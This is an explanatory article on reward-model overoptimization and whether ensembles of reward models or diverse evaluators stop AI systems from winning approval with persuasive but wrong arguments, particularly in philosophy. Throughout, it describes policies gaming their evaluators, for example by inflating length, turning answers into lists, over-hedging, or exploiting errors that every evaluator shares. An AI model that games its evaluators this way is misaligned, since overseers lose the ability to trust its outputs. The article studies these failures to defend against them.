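# Reward-model ensembles and diverse evaluators as a defence against winning approval with bad arguments

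## How can an AI win approval without being right, and why is philosophy exposed?

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human preferences to predict how much people would approve of a given output. Developers use its predictions to train chatbots and other AI systems. Every reward model makes mistakes, and a system trained for high scores tends to drift towards the outputs that its reward model overrates. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one, in the hope that when one model overrates an output, the others will give it an ordinary score.

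The same idea extends to other evaluators. An evaluator is any person, reward model or AI judge (a language model instructed to grade) that scores an output. A developer can replace one AI judge with a panel, or a uniform group of human raters with a varied one. This protection would be most valuable where nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. Philosophy is the clearest case, but it is also where evaluators might all share the same weakness.

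### Training on approval

Training from human preferences starts with comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. Once developers have thousands of these choices, they fit a reward model to them, usually a language model with an extra component that gives a single number. The standard rule for the fit, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If outputs *a* and *b* have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a person prefers *a* is

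1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then score outputs that no person has read.

The policy is the model that produces the outputs. Developers commonly raise its scores in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This process repeats over many rounds. In best-of-n, the policy doesn't change. It produces n outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

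Researchers measure how strongly either method has optimised using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 drafts and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

This procedure favours true claims only to the extent that the people who made the comparisons did. If they tend to prefer confident prose, or arguments that support what they already believe, the reward model learns to score those features highly and the policy learns to supply them. A persuasion exploit is a feature of an argument that wins approval without making the argument better. Selection for high scores is enough to produce such exploits, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

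### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means continuing to push a score up after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped rising or started to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Practitioners had often seen the effect, but careful measurement came later because it requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of outputs, and human judgments are expensive.

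Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by treating one reward model's scores as correct by definition. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies alone and tracked how the gold score changed.

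The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, levelled off, and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the gold score of the original policy at zero, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R fitted two simple curves:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at the start and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. By this formula, a developer who goes that far has gained no quality overall, but has a higher proxy score than at any earlier point. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so the later part of the curve was a prediction.

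Gao and colleagues offered several explanations, of which two matter most for ensembles. The first is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent random error. Picking the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to how much each varies. If both follow bell curves of equal width, half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise slows improvement but never reverses it, so it cannot explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues pointed mainly to the second explanation, which is that the reward model fails outside the range of its training examples. For example, longer answers may really have been better among those that people compared. The reward model therefore learns to favour length, and continues to do so far beyond the point where any reader would want more.

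Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the result, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no improvement over chance.

Four years of later work have confirmed the basic shape. Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but with smaller gains each time. Gao and colleagues had derived a similar result from their own curve. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, and the extra stages don't remove the loss due to noise.

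Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a given amount of human feedback can improve a policy. They repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n up to 8,192. In their theoretical model, true quality follows a bell curve, and the achievable gain grows at most with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The experiments fitted the second part well. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. They advise letting the policy move away from its starting point only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. More labels from the same source therefore help, but protecting against harder optimization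 this way takes a very large number of them.

The evidence on stronger policies is less settled. Gao and colleagues (2022) compared only two policy sizes and saw about the same amount of overoptimization in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites that result alongside other work in which more capable agents often reached higher proxy scores and lower true scores than weaker ones. The 2022 experiment also left out policies that manipulate their evaluator, because models were too weak to do so. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might break down once models could. Systems in 2026 are far stronger, so it would be unwise to treat the 2022 curves as a forecast for them.

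A study of creative writing comes closest to philosophy, since a story has no answer key either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained their gold judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then trained smaller AI judges from the gold judge and used the smaller judges' preferences to train policies. In one run, the policy's gold rating, a chess-style score computed from head-to-head contests, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. At that same step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a rating of 542.

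More accurate judges did not reliably train better writers. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered at once, yet in seven of eight matched settings they trained policies with lower peak ratings. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. But in one comparison that held the method fixed, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary examples is a weak guide to how well it will work when a policy is trained against it.

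The gold judge also had weaknesses. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the top-rated version of a policy began with the same line, which a judge that sees two stories at a time is unlikely to notice. Raychev and colleagues used a different AI judge to check the advantage of the judges that answered immediately. It preferred the stories from those judges' policies in 42 of 80 contests, which is close to chance.

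### Questions without a gold score

As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the gold-and-proxy design measures the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people actually want. Their example of the second gap is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, and won approval without holding anything. This gap is zero in their experiment because they treat the gold model's labels as the truth, but it may be most of the problem in philosophy.

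*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions as those that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for resolving them, but on which people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Standard examples are questions about ethics, free will and consciousness. Whether a chemical causes cancer and whether a fast method exists for factoring large numbers are not conceptual questions, even if they are hard to answer. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms is consistent, but not whether an axiom captures what people mean by fairness.

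If a newspaper reports that a town council passed its budget by seven votes to two, and an AI-written summary calls the vote unanimous, a hurried rater may prefer that summary because it reads well. A second rater with the article open will catch the mistake, and so will a careful AI judge. A developer can therefore use slow, careful checks to build a gold score for summaries, and use it to find where quick approval goes wrong.

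An essay might instead conclude that utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is the correct moral theory. The developer can't check that conclusion by opening an article. They could train a large gold model on ratings by professional philosophers, but its scores would predict what philosophers approve of, and the developer would still need to find out whether that approval tracks the truth.

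Philosophical work can still be assessed because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, people can often rate an argument without knowing whether its conclusion is true. For example, an objection to utilitarianism based on infinite amounts of value is sensible in general, but nearly irrelevant if the defender has restricted the theory to finite cases. Two readers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree about that. Cooper and colleagues have collected expert ratings of this kind into a dataset, which can serve as a target for AI judges. These ratings are a better target than agreement with a conclusion, but they are still human judgments, and a policy can learn to please the people who make them.

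### Persuasive and wrong

Wei Dai, an independent writer on decision theory and AI safety, has raised this worry for years. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy to the hands in AI-generated pictures, which then often had four or six fingers. Hands were hard for image generators partly because good training examples were scarce. But anyone can recognize a bad hand at a glance, people understand how hands are built, and developers can take more photographs if they need more examples. Philosophy has the same shortage of good examples without these advantages. Wei Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands, as one would expect of a problem with quick and reliable feedback.

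In the discussion below the post, one commenter saw no reason to single out philosophy, because its trouble was a special case of a general problem. The commenter argued that training on human approval always favours outputs that look good over outputs that are good, so an AI could just as well propose a bad economic policy that looks good. The commenter also asked what exactly would go wrong if AI systems did not become good at philosophy in time. Wei Dai answered that developers will optimize AI systems for persuasion, and people will not know how to defend themselves against "bad but persuasive philosophical arguments". Wei Dai added that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy. The commenter seems right that the mechanism is general, but philosophy lacks a later correction. The effects of a bad policy eventually show up in prices and unemployment, while there may never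 be a fact that exposes a bad argument about what has moral value.

Jan Leike worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike's approach relies on the principle that judging work is easier than doing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrates this with sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and with smartphones, which buyers can choose between without being able to build one. But when Wei Dai asked about philosophy in the discussion of a December 2022 post by Leike, Leike largely conceded the point, writing that evaluation in philosophy is often much harder and may not always be easier than producing the work. It is easy to picture an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that persuades its readers and resists refutation, but much harder to picture a false claim about mathematics,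 algorithms or data that does both.

Leike offered a different reassurance, that the list of philosophical problems people must solve to avoid the worst risks is probably short, and that some questions, such as which beings deserve moral consideration, can wait. Wei Dai replied that even a short list could be a big problem, and was especially concerned that training might appear to have worked when it had not, in which case nobody would know that anything needed fixing.

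*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) generalises the contrast between philosophy and technical work by sorting research according to how people can evaluate it. In some fields, they can watch a number, such as a model's error rate. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they rely on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they have none of these when they must judge the work, and can only think and argue about it. This category includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates.

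The classification depends on how the work can be checked, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because astronomers could test its predictions. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, citing the deep and lasting disagreements in these fields. He grants, though, that philosophers often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answer.

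That last allowance supports a more hopeful view. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that recognizing good philosophy is generally easier than producing it. His example is Derek Parfit, the English moral philosopher, whose work many readers can tell is very good without being able to match it. Human philosophers could therefore train AI systems somewhat better than themselves by grading the systems' reasoning, and those systems could grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog grants that this process may fail, for instance if equally skilled reasoners can reach different conclusions, or if at some level recognizing good work is no longer easier than producing it.

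The argument has some force, but its evidence comes from work that nobody had optimized against the reader. Parfit did not choose each chapter from 60,000 versions by using a model of the audience to score them. Carlsmith notes that a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and that such evidence may be harder to get with an AI. The overoptimization experiments give a reason to take the difference in optimization seriously. Approval and quality rose together under light selection, but quality stopped rising with approval under heavy selection. People have learned to trust their judgment of philosophy under light selection. Nobody has measured how approval and quality change with selection for philosophical arguments, and without a gold score nobody can measure it in the same way.

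If one evaluator's approval is unsafe to optimize, the natural remedy is to use several. How much that helps depends on whether their errors are private or shared. A private error is one that an evaluator makes independently of the others. Averaging many scores tends to cancel such errors, and a cautious rule such as taking the lowest score can block an output that only one evaluator overrates. Neither method removes a shared error, which all the evaluators make about the same output and in the same direction. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all favour length, and philosophers with the same education may all find the same bad argument convincing. Do more evaluators, and more varied ones, make it harder to win approval with a bad argument, or do they mostly make the same mistakes?

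## How does combining several reward models make exploitation harder?

To exploit an ensemble, a policy must produce an output whose combined score is too high. How hard that is depends partly on how the developer combines the scores.

### Rules for combining scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compares the three standard rules for combining reward models. Suppose k reward models give an output the scores R₁ to Rₖ, with average m.

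- Mean: m = (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- Minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, Rₖ
- Variance penalty: m − λ · [(R₁ − m)² + … + (Rₖ − m)²]/k

The expression in square brackets, divided by k, is the variance of the scores, which grows as the models disagree more. The developer chooses λ, the weight on disagreement, and Coste and colleagues settled on 0.5. Unlike the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are forms of conservative aggregation, in which low or conflicting scores count heavily.

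Imagine five reward models scoring four philosophy essays whose true quality we happen to know:

| Essay | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 2 | 1.5, 2, 2, 2, 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| B: weak, but one model overrates it | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.52 |
| C: excellent, but one model underrates it | 3 | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 1.68 |
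| D: poor, but all five overrate it | 0 | 2.5, 3, 3, 3, 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.95 |

Among essays A, B and C, the mean ranks the weak essay B level with the excellent essay C, and both above A. The two conservative rules choose A, which is a safe choice but not the best one. The minimum even puts C below B, because a low score from one model is enough to set an essay's final score. Coste and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of the minimum. When essay D is included, however, it wins under every rule.

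The rules also differ in how much a persuasion exploit raises the combined score. Suppose an exploit adds b points to the score from one of five models, and the other four score the essay correctly. The minimum doesn't change. The mean rises by b/5, a fifth of what the exploit would gain against a single model, but this gain has no upper limit, so a large enough error still wins. Under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the gain is b/5 − 0.08b², which never exceeds an eighth of a point and becomes a loss once b passes 2.5.

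If the same exploit fools four of the five models, the variance penalty is much less effective. The gain is now 0.8b − 0.08b², which reaches 2 points when b is 5. The variance is the same whether only one model is wrong or only one is right. The minimum still doesn't change, which is its main advantage. If at least one model doesn't overrate each output, the minimum can't exceed the true quality, so an essay with a minimum score of 3 must deserve at least a 3. That model can be a different one for each essay.

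All this assumes that the scores share a scale, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model that adds 10 points to every answer to a given question predicts the same choices as before. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum is then meaningless, because a model with inflated scores will almost never give the lowest one and so has almost no effect on the result. They fixed this by adding a small term to the training objective, which pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. They also tried the median, which would have given B and C their true scores in the table, and a penalty based on the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores.

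### Shared and private error

Essay D wins because the models all make the same mistake. To see how much such mistakes matter in general, write each score as a sum of three parts:

score from model i = true quality + shared error + private error of model i

The shared error is the same for every model but varies from output to output. If it were also the same for every output, it would do no harm here. For example, if all the models overrate every essay on free will by one point, the ranking of those essays doesn't change.

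Suppose each model's total error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. If the private errors are independent of each other and of the shared error, only the shared error can produce that correlation. The shared error therefore has variance rs², and each private error has the remaining (1 − r)s².

Now average the k scores. Every score contains the same shared error, so the average contains it too, at full size. The private errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average is (1 − r)s²/k. Adding the two gives the error variance of the mean score:

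s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formula without splitting the error into parts. The variance of a sum of k errors contains k variances, each s², and k(k − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing this sum by k² gives the formula. This version also covers models whose correlations differ from pair to pair, with r as the average. Statisticians have long used the same calculation for surveys, where interviewing a second person from the same household adds less information than interviewing someone from another household.

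If each reward model's error has variance s² = 1 and any two models' errors have correlation r = 0.5, averaging two models' scores lowers the error variance to 0.75, averaging five lowers it to 0.6, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.505. Adding the second model reduces the variance more than adding the next ninety-eight. However many models are averaged, the variance stays above 0.5, the level that two models with independent errors would reach.

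### The best of 1,000 drafts

Error variance doesn't directly measure how good the chosen output will be. To estimate that, suppose a policy writes 1,000 drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest mean score. Suppose also that true quality and each model's error are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the errors are independent of quality. Let v be the error variance of the mean score.

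The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, according to the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The scores contain both quality and error, so their variance is 1 + v, and the winner's score averages 3.24 × √(1 + v). Quality and lucky error contribute to it in proportion to their variances, so the real share is 1/(1 + v). The winner's expected true quality is therefore

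3.24/√(1 + v).

| Evaluators | v | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Five models, r = 0 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 2.96 | 0.59 |
| Five models, r = 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 1.54 |
| Unlimited models, r = 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |
| A perfect evaluator | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |

Using a single noisy model instead of a perfect evaluator lowers quality by 0.95 points. Five independent models recover about 70% of that loss. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 recover less than 30%, and the recovery stays below 40% however many more are added.

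Averaging the reward models' scores works well in this setting. If five models have independent, normally distributed errors with variance 1, the average error has a variance of 0.2 and the lowest has a variance of about 0.45, so ranking drafts by their minimum score is noisier. Conservative rules, such as taking the minimum, protect against kinds of error that this model leaves out.

Overrating also depends on how many drafts the winner is chosen from. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overrating of the best of K drafts is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant offset, where v measures the spread of the errors. Halving v therefore allows K to be squared without changing the bound. If one model is used to choose among 1,000 drafts, five independent models would allow 1,000⁵ drafts for the same bound. Five models with a correlation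 of 0.5 would allow 100,000, and an unlimited number of them would allow a million. Ensembles therefore allow harder optimization, but shared error limits how much.

### Agreement on a mistake

The conservative rules do no better than the mean against shared error. Adding the same error c to all five scores of an essay raises both the mean and the minimum by c. The variance doesn't change, because every score stays the same distance from the mean, so the penalised score also rises by c.

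The minimum and the variance penalty respond to disagreement among scores, which only private errors create. In the model above, the expected variance among k scores is (1 − r)s²(k − 1)/k, which shrinks as more of the error becomes shared. With s² = 1, this variance is 0.8 for five independent models and only 0.08 for five models with r = 0.9. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of safety would therefore trust the correlated models more, even though their mean is almost as unreliable as one model's score and the independent models' mean is fairly accurate.

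No formula that uses only the scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose five models each score an essay at about 3. The essay might deserve a 3, or it might deserve a 0 and all five models overrate it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and conclude that detecting shared error takes either outside evidence about quality or further assumptions about the errors. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a system that chooses lists of items to show to users by scoring each list with a disagreement penalty. The system's reward models learn from different parts of the data stream to make their errors less alike, but the paper notes that any bias common to all of them remains.

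Outside evidence has its own errors. If a developer checks the ensemble against one stronger judge whose errors are independent of the ensemble's, every ensemble member appears to be wrong whenever the judge is wrong, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside judges with independent errors can correct for this, because only the ensemble's real errors show up against both. They think this is most credible when the two checks work differently, for example when one is an exact test of correctness. Philosophy has no exact test, so both checks would probably be judgments. In their data, two outside judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

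### Rare, very large errors

In the best-of-1,000 model, more drafts always help, because even error that the reward models share only slows improvement without reversing it. The model therefore can't explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. One possible cause is an error distribution with heavy tails.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. On a bell curve, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. With a heavy tail that falls as the cube of the error's size, doubling the error makes it only eight times rarer. An enormous score therefore most likely comes from a very good draft with a large lucky error if errors follow a bell curve, but from an ordinary draft with one gigantic error if they are heavy-tailed.

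Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a developer who accepts only outputs scoring above some threshold. They assumed that error is independent of quality. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of accepted outputs returns to the average for unselected outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that, under best-of-n, expected quality can plateau when the error is between these extremes.

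Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 drafts. In most of their settings, true quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the scores would have looked accurate on typical drafts. With bell-curve errors, the selected draft's true quality kept rising as the number of drafts grew. In five of six settings with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at roughly 100 to 1,000 drafts and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never significantly improved quality.

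Keeping the policy close to its starting point, a common precaution in reinforcement learning, doesn't rule out exploitation. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from its starting point, by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores. In a demonstration, they added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model's score. The policy at first wrote reasonable text with a few extra uses of "the", but later filled its outputs with the word.

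The choice of rule for combining scores matters much more when errors are rare and large than when they follow a bell curve. Suppose each of five models has independent errors with the cubic tail described above. Averaging divides one model's error by five, but any of the five models could make one, so a given large error is about 25 times rarer in the mean than in a single model's score. A developer could therefore search through perhaps 25 times as many drafts before encountering such an error, but would still eventually encounter one. The minimum is far too high only if all five models make a very large error about the same draft, so doubling the size of the error makes it 8⁵, or about 33,000, times rarer.

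It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found scores that mostly looked like a bell curve, although they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts. They suspect that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured arose instead because error depends on quality.

That can reverse progress even when every error follows a bell curve. Gui and colleagues show that if bad outputs have the noisiest scores, best-of-n can end up worse than choosing at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for when the trouble starts. Suppose right answers score higher on average, by a gap g, but wrong answers have scores that are more spread out, with a standard deviation larger by h. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

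n = exp(g²/2h²).

For a gap of 1.5 and a difference in spread of 0.5, the crossing comes at about 90 drafts. If the spread within each group comes entirely from errors, an ensemble narrows both spreads and postpones the crossing. Five independent models would postpone it to several billion drafts. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 would postpone it to about 1,800, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would postpone it to about 8,100.

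These calculations treat r as fixed, but correlation on ordinary outputs may be a poor guide to correlation on the outputs that win. With 64 drafts, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, and Gui and colleagues show that a flaw confined to a small fraction of top-scoring outputs has almost no effect until there are enough drafts to include such outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues give a reason to expect more shared error among top-scoring outputs. Disagreement within an ensemble tracks uncertainty well in close calls, but understates it for outputs far from the training data, where every model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

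A rhetorical trick that appears in one draft out of 1,000 would probably be absent from a test on 300 drafts, but a search through 1,000 drafts has a 63% chance of finding at least one example. Using the lowest of five models' scores blocks the trick if it fools only one model, but gives no more protection than a single model if it fools all five, however independent they looked in the test.

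## What did experiments with reward-model ensembles find?

Real reward models make some errors that are unique to one model and some that they share, and only experiments can show how many are of each kind. In the best-known experiments, from 2023, ensembles reduced overoptimization in most settings tested, but policies still exploited the errors that all members shared.

### Five models that differ only by chance

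Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, using openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model was an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the better one, and the proxies learned from those labels.

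The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human raters disagree at least that often.

The first experiments tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per instruction, using the 44-million-parameter proxies. With clean labels, all three combining rules reached a final gold score about 30% higher than a single reward model did on average. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gain was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either condition, but the mean did with flipped labels. The percentages depend on where zero falls on the gold scale, so they are better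 evidence that ensembles helped than of how much they helped.

The ensembles were less effective in reinforcement learning, where taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced the fall in the gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty for KL divergence from the original policy, with a weight of 0.01, stopped the fall without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy then improved much less.

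Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble's five members disagreed during training. When some training labels were flipped, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold if the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% if it trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards outputs that some members overrated and others did not, and the penalty kept the policy away from such outputs.

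Increasing the ensemble from three members to four improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little. Larger proxies and more comparisons also raised the gold score, and using ensembles raised it further. Even when the proxies were nearly as large as the policy, the two conservative rules did better than a single reward model.

The flipped labels make the test look more demanding than it is. Suppose raters choose answer *a* over answer *b* with probability p. After someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, the recorded probability is

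0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

Randomly flipping a quarter of the preference labels turns a 90% preference into a 70% preference and leaves an even split unchanged. Because the flips weaken preferences without reversing them, a reward model with enough data would still learn the right order. With limited data, the errors a model learns from the flipped labels probably depend a good deal on random variation in its own training, and ensembles are good at removing errors of that kind.

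Human mistakes are often systematic. If 70% of raters choose the more confident of two essays even when its argument is worse, additional comparisons only strengthen that preference in every reward model. The experiment by Coste and colleagues, like that of Gao and colleagues, can't reveal any fault in its gold model. Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n. Their evidence supports this for errors that arise when small models learn imperfectly from a trustworthy source, but in philosophical work the source can also be wrong.

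### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, used comparisons made by people and let the ensemble members differ more. A reward model is usually pretrained on a very large collection of text, then fine-tuned to score outputs. The researchers pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

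They used these to compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members come from the same pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, much like the ensembles of Coste and colleagues. The policies had three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant in a conversation, and writing summaries factually consistent with a source document.

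On ordinary test examples, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with the human choice between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both the Reddit and the assistant task and at all three sizes.

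The researchers also took the response that one reward model ranked highest and scored it with other reward models. Models from the same pretraining run scored it much higher than models from other runs did. They shared some errors from pretraining, even though each was fine-tuned separately. Using larger models did not close this gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward models disagreed more as the policy moved away from its starting point.

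These findings help to explain a negative result from 2022, when Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label next. Afrin and Shihab report that this worked no better than choosing at random, and that the ensemble's apparent uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained network.

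Pretraining ensembles did better than fine-tuning ensembles in the main comparison. In the Reddit task, the researchers used the largest reward models to pick outputs under best-of-n, then counted how often the picks beat the policy's ordinary summaries according to an even larger T5 reward model. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of a fine-tuning ensemble raised this to 87.3%, and a pretraining ensemble reached 90%. The fine-tuning ensemble's picks therefore lost about a seventh less often than a single model's, and the pretraining ensemble's about a third less often.

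During reinforcement learning, many policies kept improving on the scores they were trained for, but their scores from the larger reward model eventually fell. This happened most with single reward models and often with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size.

But the larger T5 model had been trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also asked PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, which of two outputs was better. Its judgments also favoured ensembles over single models. But they showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the T5 model's judgments had, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. Checking only with the T5 model would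 have made the policies look better than they were.

Even the pretraining ensembles were fairly uniform, because their members had the same architecture and were trained on the same web text and human comparisons. The experiment shows how much varying the pretraining seed can help, but it did not test reward models trained on the judgments of different groups of people.

### Exploits that every member rewards

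Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that remained. They compared the outputs of policies trained with reinforcement learning against the original policies' outputs and the outputs in the human comparisons, and found five features that had changed greatly.

In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. After training against a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Training against a single member produced about the same share for three of the five members. Since the human comparisons showed no visible preference for lists, the reward models must have come to score them higher in some other way, for instance by extrapolating from something that tends to accompany lists.

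In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they shared with the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying. The reward models learned these mild preferences, and the policy took them much further than any of the human examples did.

Training for factual consistency had the opposite effect, making summaries shorter and leaving fewer numbers in them, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source. Ensembles of either kind improved only slightly on single models in this task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because the same simple strategy worked on every reward model, leaving little for an ensemble to correct.

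A model that writes philosophy essays could exploit its evaluators in the same way. If they reward essays that contradict nothing they know, the easiest way to score well might be to qualify every claim until nothing is left to dispute. This would be harder to notice than the charismatic manifesto that critics of AI philosophy usually imagine, because each qualification on its own looks like good scholarly practice.

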